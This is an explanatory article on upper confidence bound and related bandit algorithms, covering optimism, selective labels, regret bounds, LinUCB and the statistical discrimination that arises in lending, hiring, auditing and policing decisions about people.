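# Upper confidence bounds and optimism in decisions about people

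## Choosing people and learning only from those chosen

An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule repeatedly chooses among options whose exact worth is unknown. It estimates each option's worth from past results, adds a margin that is larger the fewer results there are, and picks the option with the highest total. This principle of treating each uncertain option as if it were as good as the data plausibly allow is called *optimism*. Websites can use such rules to pick headlines and advertisements, where any one choice matters little. More is at stake when the options are people, such as applicants for a job or a loan, or when the choice affects a person, such as a patient. The margin for uncertainty then helps determine who gets hired, who gets which drug, or whose tax return an inspector examines.

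Bank lending is a clear example of learning only from the people chosen. If a bank grants a loan, it eventually learns whether the borrower repays, but if it refuses, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple scoring rule in which a repaid loan earns the bank 1, a default costs it 1, and a refusal earns 0. Lending to an applicant who repays with probability p therefore earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average, so the bank does best by lending to everyone whose p is above one half. But the bank doesn't know p and can estimate it only from people it has already lent to.

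### The lender's problem as a bandit problem

A *bandit problem* is any problem of this shape: someone chooses repeatedly among options and sees the result of the chosen option only. The odd name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike and pay out differently, which is why each option is an *arm*. In lending or hiring, an arm is an applicant, or a group of applicants whom the decision-maker treats alike. (Pacchiano and colleagues make "accept" and "reject" the two arms instead. For a bank that takes applicants one at a time, this comes to the same thing.)

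The *reward* is what the decision-maker gets from a choice, here the gain from a repaid loan or the loss from a default. The *context* is what the bank sees about an applicant beforehand, such as income or past debts, and a bandit problem with contexts is a *contextual bandit*. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) explains that a choice that works well in one context can be terrible in another, so the aim is to find a good *policy*, a mapping from contexts to choices, rather than the one good arm sought when there are no contexts.

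The standard measure of a policy is its *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always making the best choice. On the scoring above, refusing an applicant who has an 80% chance of repaying adds 0.6 to the bank's regret, and lending to one who has a 30% chance adds 0.4. Calculating regret requires knowing the true probabilities, so it is a tool for analysing policies, and the bank can't calculate it from its own accounts. Regret also measures only the bank's loss, so a refusal that harms the applicant adds to it only insofar as the bank loses too.

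The obvious policy is the *greedy rule*, which always takes the option with the best current estimate. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes this rule as carried over from statistical learning and says it fails in bandit problems. In ordinary statistical learning, the data don't depend on the learner's choices. In a bandit problem they do, so a bank that never lends to some kind of applicant will never find out whether it should have. The remedy is *exploration*, which means making a choice partly to learn from its outcome.

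Exploration can be random, as when a bank approves every fiftieth application that it would otherwise refuse. A UCB rule explores more selectively, because its margin, the *exploration bonus*, is largest for the options with the least data. Suppose a bank has one loan left and two applicants. It has lent to 1,000 people like Anna, of whom 700 repaid, and to 10 people like Ben, of whom 6 repaid. The greedy rule picks Anna because the observed repayment rate is 70% for people like her and 60% for people like Ben. But after 1,000 loans, the true rate for people like Anna is very unlikely to be above 75%, while after only ten loans, the true rate for people like Ben could quite possibly be 80%. An optimistic rule therefore picks Ben, and Anna gets no loan. If Ben and the next few people like him default, both the estimate and the bonus for people like Ben will fall, and the bank will go back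 to lending to people like Anna.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The bank's records show outcomes only for the people it accepted. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, use the term *selective labels* for data in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes are known. In their bail example, a court finds out whether a defendant would have failed to return for the hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies with the same gap in their data in diagnostic testing, hiring, child welfare assessment, policing, credit and financial auditing.

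Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, sort loan decisions into four cells by whether the bank lends and whether the applicant would repay. The bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it lends. When it refuses, it can't tell whether it turned away a good customer or avoided a bad debt. Lee and colleagues warn against assuming that everyone refused would have defaulted, because this does the most harm to applicants from groups that lenders have long excluded. A default lowers the bank's estimate of how likely a group is to repay, but a wrong refusal produces no data that would raise it, so the bank can underrate a group for a long time.

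The gap spoils both the training of old policies and the testing of new ones. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for such a test come from the decision system one is trying to improve. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on credit in which tests on approved applicants misstated both the accuracy and the fairness of lending algorithms for applicants as a whole. Some exploration would be worthwhile for this reason alone, since it produces outcome data for people the existing policy would refuse.

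A footnote in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes unseen labels that exist for everyone but stay hidden from those that come into being only on acceptance. An error in a tax return is the first kind, since it is there whether or not anyone audits the return. Job performance is the second kind, since a person whom the firm turned down never did the job. A hidden outcome may still be discovered in some other way, but an outcome that never happened can only be inferred from people who resemble the applicant.

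### Two kinds of uncertainty

An exploration bonus is supposed to reward only *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and shrinks with more observations. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself, which more observations do not reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with the Swahili word "kichwa". Someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure whether it means head or tail as they are about the toss of a coin. They can look the word up in a dictionary, but they have no way to learn the result of the toss in advance.

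From thousands of loans, the bank may know very precisely that 60% of a group repay and still not know whether the next borrower will. That uncertainty is aleatoric, and the bank would learn almost nothing from one more loan to the group. If the 60% comes from only five loans, three of them repaid, most of the bank's uncertainty is epistemic, and a UCB rule adds a large bonus. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the distinction can make no practical difference to someone who has to decide only once. It matters when one can postpone the decision or act to learn more, as a bank does when it lends to someone partly to see whether people like them repay.

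Whether uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance depends on what information the bank looks at. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when described by a single feature, so that outcomes in the overlap look like chance, but that separate cleanly when a second feature is added. Similarly, borrowers with similar incomes might become distinguishable once a bank looks at their history of paying rent. Some of what a lender attributes to luck may therefore be its own ignorance, but making more loans with the old application form would not reveal it.

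Selective labels also complicate the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that goes away with more data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that whether it goes away depends on where the data come from. The proof uses two regions and a hidden coin. All the training data come from region 0, where outcomes are fair coin flips independent of the hidden coin. In region 1, the outcome equals the hidden coin. A million observations from region 0 therefore don't reduce the uncertainty about region 1 at all, while a single observation from region 1 removes it.

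Young's construction can be applied to lending, which Young does not discuss, by letting region 0 stand for the kinds of applicant a bank accepts and region 1 for the kinds it refuses. The bank could then lend for decades and learn nothing about the people it turns away. This case is extreme, because one group's repayment record usually helps predict a similar group's, and statistical models rely on such similarities. Young also considers a milder case, in which a small share of the data comes from region 1. The uncertainty then shrinks, but very little until the sample is large enough to include at least an observation or so from that region. Lending to a small share of the applicants it would normally refuse can therefore teach a large bank enough, while a small bank may make too few of these loans to learn anything useful.

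Even so, exploration can't recover everything. Lee and colleagues note that the outcome a refused applicant would have had is unobservable in principle. By accepting someone similar next time, the bank can learn how people like that applicant tend to do, but this comes too late for the person it already refused. Lee and colleagues also expect predictions to be least certain for groups that lenders have historically excluded, because the exclusion kept the data from accumulating.

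### A chance, a treatment or a burden

Exploration doesn't always benefit the person chosen for it. It has looked like a benefit so far because the examples have come from lending, but this doesn't hold for every bandit problem involving people. The mathematics includes arms and rewards, but not whether anyone would want to be chosen.

In hiring and lending, the options are people, and being selected gives them an opportunity. Consider a firm that has never hired anyone from a particular college. Its estimate for a graduate of that college is uncertain, and an optimistic rule counts the uncertainty in her favour, so she gets an interview that the greedy rule might well have denied her. Exploration usually benefits the person selected, although a loan that the borrower can't repay doesn't help the borrower. When places are scarce, an applicant with a better estimate loses the interview to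 her.

In medicine, the arms are treatments, and the person receives one. In the simplest version, which Slivkins describes, a doctor prescribes one of several treatments to a patient, observes how well it works, and then sees the next patient. The patient appears in the model only as context, if at all. If the doctor explores, the current patient gets a treatment that looks worse on present evidence, for the sake of later patients. The doctor tries it because it may turn out to be better. Concern for the current patient goes back to the original application of bandit problems, which, according to Slivkins, was the design of "ethical" medical trials that yield useful data with as little harm to the patients as possible.

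Route advice works the same way with lower stakes. Sending a driver down a little-known road gives a navigation service data on how fast the road is, but the driver may arrive late. In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) use driving directions to motivate one of their examples and describe exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one. They distinguish their problem from the allocation of bank loans because nothing is scarce, and the service could give every user the best available option if it were known. No rival is passed over, and the person explored on bears the burden directly. A daily commuter may benefit later from the data, but someone passing through town once will not. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) considered the ethics of such automated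 experiments urgent because large populations depend on the systems involved, including transport and healthcare.

In tax audits, the person is again the option being chosen, but selection is now a burden. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the US Internal Revenue Service to frame audit selection as a bandit problem. Each arm is a taxpayer, the context is about 500 items, mostly from the tax return, and the reward is the amount by which an audit corrects the tax. A high score therefore means that the agency expects to find a lot of unpaid tax. If two returns have the same expected correction, an optimistic rule ranks the one with the less certain estimate higher because it might hide more unpaid tax, so the kind of uncertainty that helps a job applicant get an interview makes a taxpayer more likely to be audited.

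Many of the people selected for audit in this way will have done nothing wrong. The agency already audits a random sample of returns every year, almost line by line, and from 2006 to 2014 about half of these audits ended with no change to the return. For those taxpayers the audit was only a burden, and critics have objected to random audits for this reason. Optimism is more selective than a random draw, but among returns with similar estimates it selects those that are hard to predict, which are not necessarily dishonest.

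Policing has the same structure, with neighbourhoods as the arms. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models officers who discover incidents only where they patrol, although residents' reports can supply some information about other areas. An optimistic patrol rule would send officers to districts with little data because crime there might be high, and everyone living there would face extra scrutiny whatever they had done. Whether this is worse than the greedy rule depends on where one lives. The greedy rule keeps sending officers back to where they found crime before, so an optimistic rule could be a relief for residents of a heavily patrolled district.

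Optimism thus favours little-known people when selection is an opportunity and disadvantages them when it is a burden. When the decision is which treatment to give someone, optimism can give them a worse one for the benefit of strangers. The alternatives also have drawbacks. The greedy rule may never correct a mistaken refusal, random exploration chooses without regard to how much can be learned, and a cautious rule that marks people down for uncertainty excludes the applicants with the thinnest records. When does optimism treat people better than these alternatives, and when worse?

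## How an upper confidence bound is calculated and why it works

UCB1, the textbook version of the rule, uses only the number of times the decision-maker has chosen each option and that option's average result. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) derived UCB1 from a rule that Agrawal published in 1995 and proved a limit on UCB1's regret that holds after any number of choices, not only in the long run.

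Suppose a firm hires from two groups of applicants, A and B, and records a 1 for each hire who works out and a 0 for each who doesn't. Each group is an arm. Under UCB1, the firm first hires one person from each group. Before every later hire, it gives each group the score

average result + √(2 ln t / n)

and hires from the group with the higher score. Here n is the number of hires from that group so far, t is the number of hires from all groups together, and ln is the natural logarithm.

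### Where the bonus comes from

The square root comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n results between 0 and 1, the chance that their average falls short of the true mean by a or more is at most e^(−2na²). If a is √(2 ln t / n), the exponent becomes −4 ln t, and the chance is at most 1/t⁴. The true success rate is therefore very unlikely to be above the score.

Say the firm has made 110 hires, with 60 successes among 100 people from A and 5 among 10 from B. The natural logarithm of 110 is 4.70, so A scores 0.60 + √(9.40/100) = 0.907 and B scores 0.50 + √(9.40/10) = 1.470. The firm hires from B, although B has the lower success rate. If B's rate stays at 0.50, B's bonus shrinks with every hire from B, and A's score overtakes B's after about 48 more, when B has 58 hires in total. By then A's score has risen to 0.918, although the firm has hired no one else from A, because ln t grows while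 A's n stays the same. The same effect will later raise B's score enough for the firm to hire from B again, so UCB1 never permanently excludes either group.

No success rate can exceed 1, so a bound of 1.470 is correct but loose. It is loose partly because the level of confidence is extreme. At t = 110, the allowed chance of error, 1/t⁴, is about one in 146 million. Auer and colleagues need a chance this small because their proof adds up the chances of error over every round and every possible number of past hires from each group, and the total has to stay finite. The rest of the looseness comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which covers any results between 0 and 1 and allows for as much random variation at a success rate of 2% as at 50%, although yes/no outcomes vary much less when success is rare.

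Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, remove much of this slack. Their score is the largest rate q for which n × d(p, q) ≤ ln t, where p is the observed rate and

d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the "KL" in the name. It measures how poorly a true rate of q would fit an observed rate of p. It grows without limit as q approaches 1 (unless every result so far was a success), so the score can't exceed 1. Garivier and Cappé also show that the ordinary formula works with half of UCB1's bonus. Both proofs need a small extra term, which the table omits. Garivier and Cappé recommend dropping it from KL-UCB in practice.

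| Rule | Score of A (60 of 100) | Score of B (5 of 10) | B hires when A overtakes, if B stays at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 0.907 | 1.470 | 58 |
| Half of UCB1's bonus | 0.753 | 0.985 | 38 |
| KL-UCB | 0.741 | 0.890 | 37 |

Most of the improvement here comes from halving the bonus, but the divergence matters more when success is rare. For a group with 2 successes in 100 hires, the halved bonus gives a bound of 0.173 at t = 110, while KL-UCB gives 0.095. All three rules still choose B for the next hire, but they differ in how many people from B the firm hires before it returns to A.

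### Why optimism works

An option may have the highest score because it really is good, in which case the firm loses nothing by choosing it. It may also have the highest score because the firm knows little about it. Choosing it then produces the missing data, which shrinks the bonus and brings the average closer to the true value. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, makes the general argument that an optimistic choice either earns a large reward or quickly shows that the optimistic belief was wrong.

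A firm that underestimates a group and stops hiring from it gets no new data to correct the mistake. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) traces the greedy rule's losses to underestimates of the best option and describes the bonus as a deliberate upward bias in the estimates.

The proof that UCB1 has low regret makes this precise. Write r for a group's bonus, and suppose that every group's average lies within r of its true rate, as it almost always does. Let μ be the true rate of the group the firm has just chosen and μ* the true rate of the best group. Then:

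1. The chosen group's average is at most μ + r, so its score is at most μ + 2r.
2. The firm chose it because its score was at least as high as the best group's score.
3. The best group's score is at least μ*.

Therefore μ + 2r ≥ μ*, so the chosen group falls short of the best one by at most 2r. The gap Δ = μ* − μ is fixed and r shrinks with every hire from that group, so the firm can't keep choosing a worse group for long. Substituting the formula for r gives a limit of about 8 ln T / Δ² hires from that group out of T in total. Each of these hires adds Δ to the regret on average, for a total of at most about 8 ln T / Δ. Auer and colleagues prove this for any number of hires, with a small constant added for the rare occasions when an average is more than r from the true value.

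Because of the logarithm, mistakes become rarer over time, but the guarantee is loose. If the true rates are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, it only limits hires from B to about 7,400 of the first 10,000. *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm* (Khamaru and Zhang, 2024) derives the number of times each option is chosen in the long run. Under its formula, the rule in effect keeps all the scores equal. In this example, the formula gives about 880 hires from B in the first 10,000 (a regret of about 88 successful hires) and 2,500 in the first million (a regret of about 250).

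The logarithmic bound is not very useful when two groups are nearly equal, because it divides by Δ. To get a bound that covers this case, Slivkins splits the groups at some small gap ε. Groups within ε of the best add at most εT to total regret, however often the firm picks them. The other groups, of which there are at most K, together add at most about K ln T / ε. With the best choice of ε, total regret is at most of the order of √(KT ln T), whatever the true rates are. The average loss per hire therefore shrinks towards zero as hires accumulate.

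Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any rule that does reasonably well whatever the true rates are must, in the long run, choose a worse option at least about ln T / d(μ, μ*) times. The result doesn't cover rules such as always hiring from A. With rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the divergence is 0.0204, and the formula gives about 450 hires from B in 10,000, though this is only a rough guide because the bound holds in the limit. Garivier and Cappé prove that KL-UCB attains the bound for yes/no outcomes. So under any rule that reliably learns which group is better, some applicants from that group will lose places to applicants from the worse one.

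All of these results concern totals or averages, so they can obscure very bad individual runs. Garivier and Cappé note that regret in simulations is usually small but occasionally enormous. Sometimes the best option starts with a few unlucky results while a worse one starts well, and the rule then neglects the best option for a very long time. Good rules make this rare but not impossible. The guarantees also assume that each group's success rate stays the same, so they don't hold without modification if the applicants or the job change.

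### Scoring people by their features

UCB1 suits a firm that treats everyone in a group alike. UCB1 can't treat each applicant as a separate arm, because the firm hires a person once and never gets a second result. To learn about one applicant from others, the rule has to use their features. LinUCB does this with a linear regression. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) developed it in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* to choose news stories for visitors to Yahoo's front page. In a test on 33 million recorded events, it drew 12.5% more clicks than a bandit rule that ignored features.

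Describe each applicant by a list of numbers x. LinUCB estimates a weight for each feature from past results and gives the applicant the score

predicted value + α √(x′ V⁻¹ x).

V is a matrix (a table of numbers) that summarises the features of everyone hired so far. It starts as the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and each hire adds the products of that person's features. The expression under the root is small if the firm has hired many people with similar combinations of features and large if it hasn't. If the only feature equals 1 for everyone, V is n + 1 and the bonus is α/√(n + 1), which has the same shape as UCB1's bonus.

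An applicant can be unusual because of a combination of features, even when each feature is common. Suppose the first feature is +1 for a university degree and −1 for an apprenticeship, and the second is +1 for earlier work in an office and −1 for work on a factory floor. Of the firm's 100 past hires, 45 were graduates from offices, 45 were former apprentices from factories, and 5 came from each of the mixed combinations. The diagonal entries of V are then 101 and the other two are 80. For a graduate from an office, x′V⁻¹x is 0.011 and its square root is 0.105. For a graduate from a factory, they are 0.095 and 0.309. The second applicant's bonus is nearly three times as large because the firm has hired only 5 people with that combination, although it has hired 50 graduates and 50 people from factories.

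The bonus depends on which features the firm records and how it scales them. If someone is unusual in a way that the application form doesn't capture, that doesn't raise their bonus. Doubling all of a person's feature values doubles their bonus, so a candidate with extreme values can get a large one even if their combination of features is ordinary. The linear model also treats the two mixed combinations as mirror images, so hiring a graduate from a factory lowers the bonus for a former apprentice from an office as much as it does for another graduate from a factory. If the linear model is wrong, the firm may believe it has learned about kinds of people it has never hired.

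The multiplier α sets how much weight lack of data gets relative to predicted quality. Li, Chu and colleagues give a formula that puts α at about 2.4 for 95% confidence, which makes the two bonuses 0.25 and 0.73. They add that the formula's value can be larger than necessary and that tuning it may improve results. When the options are job candidates, tuning α also affects who gets the job.

Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, use the same regression for hiring but fit it separately for each social group, because a test score or a reference letter may mean different things in different groups. Each group then has its own V. If the firm has hired 20 people from a minority in the same proportions as before (9, 9, 1 and 1), a minority graduate from an office has a root of 0.232 instead of 0.105. Two people with identical features can therefore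 receive different bonuses because the firm has less experience with one of their groups.

For yes/no outcomes, a linear prediction can fall below 0 or rise above 1. *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (Li, Lu and Zhou, 2017) analyses UCB-GLM, which replaces the straight line with a curve such as the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the weighted sum of the features. The algorithm begins with some random choices, estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, and then adds the same kind of bonus as LinUCB. Because the curve always rises, ranking people by z also ranks them by probability, so the algorithm can add the bonus directly to z. A study of 88,666 job applications tested this algorithm in hiring.

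The same bonus on z has different effects at different probabilities. Adding 0.5 to z raises an applicant's probability from 50% to 62%, but from 10% to only 15%. To compensate, the theory uses a larger α where the curve is flat, because yes/no results there give less information about z. With that α, regret grows roughly in proportion to d√T, where d is the number of features, regardless of how many applicants compete for each place. Neural networks have no equally simple formula for the bonus, so optimism requires other methods.

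### Rules that explore by chance

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the data so far. The firm starts with a prior belief about each group's success rate and updates it after each result. Before each hire, it draws a rate for each group at random from its current beliefs and hires from the group with the higher draw. If the firm starts by treating all rates as equally likely, then after 60 successes in 100 hires from A and 5 in 10 from B, Thompson sampling picks B about 26% of the time, while UCB1 always picks B given the same data.

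Epsilon-greedy is cruder. With probability ε the firm chooses an option at random, and otherwise it chooses the one with the best current estimate. If ε is 0.1 and there are two groups, B has a 5% chance at the next hire. That chance stays the same however clear it becomes that B is worse, so the firm would hire from B about 500 times in 10,000 hires and 50,000 times in a million. UCB1 would choose B more often in the first 10,000 hires (about 880 times), but only about 2,500 times in a million.

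The firm can let ε fall over time, and Auer and colleagues prove logarithmic regret for a version in which it falls in proportion to 1/t. To set ε correctly, the firm needs to know roughly how large the gap is between the best and second-best options. In their simulations, a well-tuned version beat almost every other method, but performance quickly became much worse when the tuning was bad. The method also did poorly when there were many inferior options of differing quality, because it explores hopeless options as often as promising ones.

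The three rules differ in how they treat people with identical features. Suppose two such applicants compete for one place, and the firm uses one regression for everyone. LinUCB gives them the same score, and the published algorithm breaks ties arbitrarily, which need not mean randomly. A program that takes the first name on the list would favour the same person every time. Thompson sampling normally draws one set of weights for all applicants, so the two tie again and the same problem arises. Epsilon-greedy gives them equal chances when it explores, but needs another way to break the tie when it doesn't.

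If the two applicants apply on different days, LinUCB can treat them differently only if the data or the competition has changed in between. Under Thompson sampling, the firm may accept one and refuse the other only because it drew different weights. Chance can also separate them under epsilon-greedy, and the applicant picked at random may be someone the firm already knows a lot about. If a refused applicant asks for a reason, the firm can give a score and a comparison under LinUCB, but under the other two rules an honest answer may have to mention a random draw.

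### Why the data call for wider intervals

An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the amount of data doesn't depend on how the results turned out. Hiring decisions that respond to results break this assumption. For example, suppose a firm hires one person from a group whose true success rate is 50%. If the hire fails, the firm never returns to the group, and if the hire succeeds, it takes on exactly one more. The observed success rate is 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time, and 100% a quarter of the time, for an average of 37.5%. The average is below the true rate because the firm stops collecting data after a failure, so a low estimate is never corrected by later results.

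For UCB1, Slivkins solves the problem by imagining that each group's results are written on a tape in advance and that the firm reads the next one whenever it hires from the group. The bound must then hold simultaneously for every number of results the firm might read, so it doesn't matter when the firm stops. This requirement is another reason the bonus is so large.

Features make the problem harder because past results influence which applicants the firm hires next, and therefore which features enter the regression. The simple formula for LinUCB's bonus assumes that results are independent given the features. Li, Lu and Zhou point out that this assumption can fail when a bandit rule chose those features. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, prove a bound that doesn't need the assumption and holds at all times simultaneously.

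Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity*, find that the safer bound is wider than the ordinary regression interval by a factor of about √(d ln T), where d is again the number of features and T is the number of decisions. Ignoring constants, that factor is nearly ten for ten features and 10,000 decisions. They cite proofs that, with two or more features, no method can avoid a factor of this order in the worst case.

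Ordinary intervals become valid again in large samples if the rule is *stable*, which for separate groups means that the number of times it chooses each group becomes predictable. Khamaru and Zhang ran 5,000 simulations of a choice between two options with the same true mean. Under UCB, the errors in the estimated mean followed the bell curve that ordinary intervals rely on, but under epsilon-greedy they didn't. Epsilon-greedy can settle on either of two equal options by luck, whereas UCB ends up choosing both about equally often. Praharaj and Khamaru report that other researchers have since proved LinUCB stable too.

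An auditor may therefore be able to use standard methods to estimate a group's success rate from the records of a UCB rule, provided that the firm has made many decisions and updated its scores after each one. But many employers hire a whole cohort before they see how anyone performs. Khamaru and Zhang cite a proof that when decisions come in batches, ordinary confidence intervals can fail under UCB and Thompson sampling as well as under epsilon-greedy.

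## How groups stay underrated when nobody explores

Suppose that 60% of the people in some group would do well in a job. An employer doesn't know this and keeps hiring from the group only as long as at least half of its hires so far have worked out. It starts with three trial hires. The chance that at most one of them succeeds is 0.4³ + 3 × 0.6 × 0.4², or about 35%, and in that case the employer gives up on the group. With thirty trial hires, the chance of giving up at the end of the trial is about 10%. A longer trial makes this mistake less likely, but an employer that has given up hires no one else from the group, so it never gets the data that would correct the mistake.

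These figures assume that the employer reviews the group's record once, at the end of the trial. Under a strict greedy rule, the employer would review it again after every later hire, so a group that passed the trial could still fail a later review.

| Trial hires | Chance of dropping the group at the end of the trial | Chance of dropping it then or later |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 59% |
| 10 | 17% | 41% |
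| 30 | 10% | 21% |
| 100 | 2% | 3% |

An employer that starts its reviews with the first hire eventually stops hiring from the group two times in three. It stops as soon as failures outnumber successes, and if each hire has a 0.6 chance of success, the probability that this ever happens is 0.4/0.6.

Overrating a group, the opposite mistake, corrects itself because the employer keeps hiring from the group until later results bring the group's average below one half.

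The example simplifies by assuming that the employer can't tell the members of the group apart, has no other candidates to compare them with, and learns nothing from other employers.

### Equal groups with separate records

Economists call it *statistical discrimination* when unprejudiced employers treat people differently because of what their group membership seems to imply about them. One older explanation is that workers see no point in acquiring skills that employers won't credit them with. Komiyama and Noda show that a shortage of data alone can cause it.

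In the model, a long series of firms fills one vacancy each. For every vacancy, a fixed number of candidates arrives from each of two groups. Skill is a weighted sum of a candidate's features plus luck. The firm sees the features and estimates the weights with a separate regression for each group, using the shared records of all earlier hires. The first few firms have to hire from prescribed groups. Every later firm follows the greedy rule, which is to hire the candidate with the highest predicted skill.

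No firm has a reason to do anything else. Each firm hires only once, so what it learns from that hire benefits only later firms. Komiyama and Noda argue that firms that hire several people would behave much the same, as long as each firm is a small part of the market.

The two groups have the same distribution of features and the same true weights, but the firms don't know this. Komiyama and Noda call the assumption unrealistic and make it to isolate the effect of learning, since any difference in how the groups fare must then come from the data. The assumption also removes any conflict between fairness and efficiency. A firm that passes over the best candidate because she belongs to an underrated group harms itself as well as her.

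Komiyama and Noda support using separate regressions for each group with evidence such as systematic differences between letters of recommendation for women and men applying to medical faculties. Still, the result depends heavily on this choice. If the firms in the model pooled all their records in one regression, they would also learn how to judge minority candidates from every majority hire, and the problem would disappear. But where features mean different things for the two groups, firms that pooled their records would misjudge the smaller group for a different reason, because the majority's records would dominate the estimates.

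Komiyama and Noda use the term *perpetual underestimation* for cases where no firm hires anyone from a group after the starting phase. If the group supplies two of every twelve candidates, it supplies the best candidate for a sixth of the vacancies, and the firms hire none of them. The loss per vacancy never shrinks, so regret grows in proportion to the number of hires.

### The size of the pool

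Whether an underrated group recovers depends on how many candidates from the other group apply for the same vacancies. Suppose candidates have a single feature with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, as in Komiyama and Noda's simulations, and its true weight in determining skill is 1 in both groups. Firms estimate the majority's weight correctly, but a few disappointing early hires have led them to estimate the minority's at 0.3. They then predict a skill of only 1.8 for a minority candidate with a feature value of 6, which is less than the 3 they predict for an average majority candidate.

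If one candidate from each group applies for each vacancy, the minority candidate still gets the job about 16% of the time, because the majority candidate is sometimes weak enough to lose even to an underrated rival. Each of these hires adds to the records on the minority group, so the estimate of that group can recover. If ten majority candidates apply instead of one, the minority candidate gets the job only when all ten are that weak, which happens about once in 400,000 vacancies.

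Komiyama and Noda prove general versions of both outcomes. With one candidate from each group per vacancy, expected regret under the greedy rule after N hires is at most of the order of √N, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average loss per hire therefore goes to zero, and the groups end up with equal chances. With one minority candidate and more than log₂ N majority candidates per vacancy, the chance of perpetual underestimation stays substantial, shrinking no faster than an inverse power of log N, and expected regret grows almost in proportion to N. They prove the second result for a single feature.

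A modest imbalance is enough, because the number of majority candidates needed per vacancy grows only with the logarithm of the number of vacancies, N. Each majority candidate has an even chance of being above average, so the probability that all K of them are below average is 1 in 2^K. Once K exceeds log₂ N, this probability is less than 1 in N, and there is a fair chance that none of the N vacancies has only below-average majority candidates. Ten majority candidates per vacancy are enough for a thousand hires, and twenty for a million.

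The √N limit on regret for balanced groups can also be very high, because the constant in front of √N can be large. The constant is inversely proportional to the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds the ratio of the features' mean to their standard deviation. That chance is about 1 in 15 at the ratio of 1.5 used in the simulations, 1 in 740 at a ratio of 3, and less than 1 in 3 million at 5. The firms may do much better than this upper limit. But if candidates look much alike, the ratio is high, and the theorem doesn't rule out underrating that lasts longer than any real labour market would stay the same.

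For the 2021 version of the paper, Komiyama and Noda ran 4,000 simulations of 1,000 successive hires each. Every vacancy had two minority candidates and, depending on the setup, two, ten, thirty or a hundred majority candidates. The greedy rule rarely shut the minority out when the groups were equal in size, but it did so more often as the number of majority candidates rose. With ten majority candidates per vacancy, the greedy rule's results varied widely between runs because its regret kept growing in those where it had shut the minority out. The UCB rule's results varied much less, and it never shut the minority out.

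Komiyama and Noda published the paper in *Management Science* in 2024. In a related paper, *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, Baek and Makhdoumi add learning over time to the economist Edmund Phelps's static 1972 model.

The model probably understates the problem, partly because it treats workers' skills as fixed. If workers could choose whether to train, those who expected rejection would have less reason to, and Komiyama and Noda expect that this would worsen the inequality. They also expect more severe underestimation if firms share only part of their records, since each firm would have less to learn from. But separate records might have a benefit that the model doesn't capture. Firms with different records would make different mistakes, so a group that had been unlucky at one firm could still find work at another.

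### Paying firms to explore

Every firm in this market would rather leave exploration to the others, so Komiyama and Noda's first remedy is for the government to pay for it. The government uses the shared records to calculate an upper confidence bound on each candidate's predicted skill, with the wider interval that stays valid when past results influence later choices. It then offers the firm a hiring subsidy equal to the gap between this bound and the ordinary estimate. The estimate plus the subsidy equals the upper bound, so the most profitable candidate for the firm is the one the UCB rule would pick.

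Suppose a majority candidate has an estimated skill of 5.0 and an upper bound of 5.2, while a minority candidate has an estimate of 4.6 and an upper bound of 5.5. Without subsidies, the firm hires the majority candidate. If the subsidy equals the gap between the estimate and the upper bound, the firm expects 5.0 + 0.2 = 5.2 from the majority candidate and 4.6 + 0.9 = 5.5 from the minority candidate, so it hires the minority candidate and receives the 0.9 subsidy. Because the subsidy depends on uncertainty rather than group, a majority candidate with an unusual combination of features can also bring in a large one.

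Expected regret and the expected total subsidy then both grow at most on the order of √N, however unbalanced the groups are and however little the candidates vary. When the number of hires, N, rises from a thousand to a million, √N grows by a factor of about 32, so the average subsidy per hire can fall by the same factor. But the subsidy never reaches zero, which Komiyama and Noda regard as a serious drawback. Permanent programmes are harder to get approved politically, and they cost money to administer even when the payments are tiny.

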